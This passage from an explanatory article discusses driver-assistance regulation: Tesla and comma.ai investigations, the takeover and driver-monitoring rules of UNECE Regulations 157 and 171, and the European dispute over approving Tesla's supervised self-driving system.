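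The crash weakens the case for always letting the driver overrule the car. It supports the view that a cooperating car should sometimes resist the driver, if it can detect the danger reliably. It doesn't show that Autopilot would have avoided the house if the driver had done nothing.

### Sleeping drivers and add-on kits

In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the US government to act on drivers who appear to sleep in moving Teslas. His letter cited 43 videos that NBC News had identified, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He also asked whether regulators had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera covered or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat.

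These are allegations. A video can't establish that somebody was asleep rather than pretending, and 43 videos don't show how common the behaviour is among millions of cars. But if even some are genuine, they show that a person can stay disengaged long enough to be filmed.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has two open investigations into Full Self-Driving. In one, which covers 3.2 million cars, NHTSA is examining whether the system fails to detect its own limits, or to warn drivers, in poor visibility. This bears directly on takeover requests. The other covers 2.9 million cars and followed more than 50 reports of traffic violations, along with several crashes. Neither investigation is mainly about sleep.

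NHTSA is also investigating comma.ai, whose device adds automated steering and speed control to more than 350 existing car models. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that the regulator knows of five crashes, two of which reportedly killed three people in total. In some of the crashes, the car reportedly hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane, as the Fords did. NHTSA hasn't found that the device caused the crashes. More than 30,000 vehicles have the device, but we can't tell whether five crashes is a high number without knowing how far those vehicles have driven.

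### What UN rules require of the driver

The European Union, Japan and many other countries, though not the United States, approve cars under regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Regulation 157 covers Level 3 cars that keep their lane by themselves, and Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems.

#### Regulation 157

The original text of Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking or body movements. When the driver has to take over, the car issues a takeover request and continues driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure.

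The regulation's ten seconds are slightly more than the 8.7 seconds that researchers have recommended on average, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The regulation's ten seconds end when the car starts to stop, whereas the researchers' time budgets end at the hazard. The rule gives a driver time to put down a book, but it doesn't require a check that the driver has understood the traffic before the car stops steering.

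A 2025 amendment limits routine lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles, according to the *UN R157* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A more recent proposal, also listed there, would change "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction. "Deactivate" describes traded control more accurately, because the automation stops driving when the driver takes over.

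#### Regulation 171

At Level 2, responsibility never passes to the car. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. A driver who looks away and doesn't look back should get increasingly strong warnings:

| Latest time after looking away | What the car has to do |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Repeat this more strongly, with sound or vibration |
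| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over at once |
| 18 s | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 120 kilometres per hour, a car covers 600 metres in 18 seconds. A carmaker may design its system to act sooner, but a system that followed only these limits would leave enough time for a crash like the one in San Antonio.

Under Regulation 171, a look at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count, the same threshold Ford used. But the regulation also requires carmakers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road afterwards. The NTSB recommended something similar to Ford two years later. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring can't directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

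The regulation allows the automation to stay on while the driver steers, as long as the driver's input has priority. The force needed to overrule it must not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, that force produces a torque of 9.5 N·m, about six times that of the stiff spring in the earlier cyclist example. The regulation therefore permits both gentle shared steering and systems that take a lot of force to overrule.

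It also has rules for how the driver approves manoeuvres. The car may propose a manoeuvre only for a good reason, and must give the driver enough time to answer. It may carry out the manoeuvre only if the driver confirms and it has checked that the way is clear. It may not change into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, which rules out the kind of overtaking that often went wrong in the 2019 experiment.

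#### Less for the driver to do

Amendments have since reduced what drivers have to contribute. One set, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), added provisions for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself and for leaving out requests that the driver hold the wheel. It became binding on 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025).

A further set of amendments followed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. During the preparations, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that more hands-free driving and more manoeuvres without approval would bring Level 2 too close to full automation. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier rules were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and wasn't meant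 to correct safety problems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The chair's reply doesn't answer China's question, since new uses also need evidence that they are safe.

In the same month, UNECE adopted a separate regulation for cars that drive without any human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Carmakers now have a legal route to cars that need no driver, but most of the cars they sell will still need one for years.

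### The dispute over Tesla in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026. Tesla needs the support of other member states for approval across the EU. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee, meeting in private, might allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads because one country had approved it.

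A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against approval unless Tesla removed the car's ability to exceed speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). In November, RDW approved reducing the amount by which the car may exceed the limit from 50 to 10 per cent, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Where the limit is 100 kilometres per hour, the car could do 110 instead of 150. This meets only part of the Swedish objection, because the car can still break the limit.

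According to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026), Germany's transport minister supports quick approval, and Tesla has offered to change the software's name. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The new name is an improvement if names affect what drivers expect, but it won't undo what owners have already learned to expect from the car itself.

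In late November, the member states' meeting moved to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says the member states may vote then.

Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because RDW has kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes a similar lack of information in the United States. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in motorway lanes with driver assistance on, and other vehicles hit them from behind, killing both drivers. Tesla blacked out the accounts of the crashes in its reports to the regulator, so we don't know whether the cars stopped because the drivers didn't respond, because the automation made an error or for some other reason. The crashes do show that stopping in a live lane can be deadly,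 and a rule that makes cars stop when their drivers don't respond has to take this into account.

### Traded control or cooperation

Regulation 157 is based on traded control, in which the car drives until the driver takes over. Its requirements cover how the car requests a takeover and how long it waits. This arrangement does not help drivers recover the feel of the steering.

Regulation 171 is harder to classify because it allows cooperation between driver and car but does not require it. The cooperative features are that the driver stays responsible at all times, driver and car can steer together, and there are detailed rules for proposing and confirming a manoeuvre. But the regulation only requires the driver to supervise, so a carmaker can satisfy it with a car that does all the steering while the driver watches, which is the job that Bainbridge thought people could not do.

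Its amendments favour supervision even more. An inattentive driver who doesn't answer will prevent a lane change if the car needs approval first, but will let it go ahead if the car starts the manoeuvre by itself. The 2024 text already had provisions for such manoeuvres, including at least three seconds' notice "where possible". Drivers in the 2016 simulator study took 10.5 seconds on average to respond to an unlawful proposal, so three seconds is enough to stop a bad manoeuvre only if the driver has already been watching.
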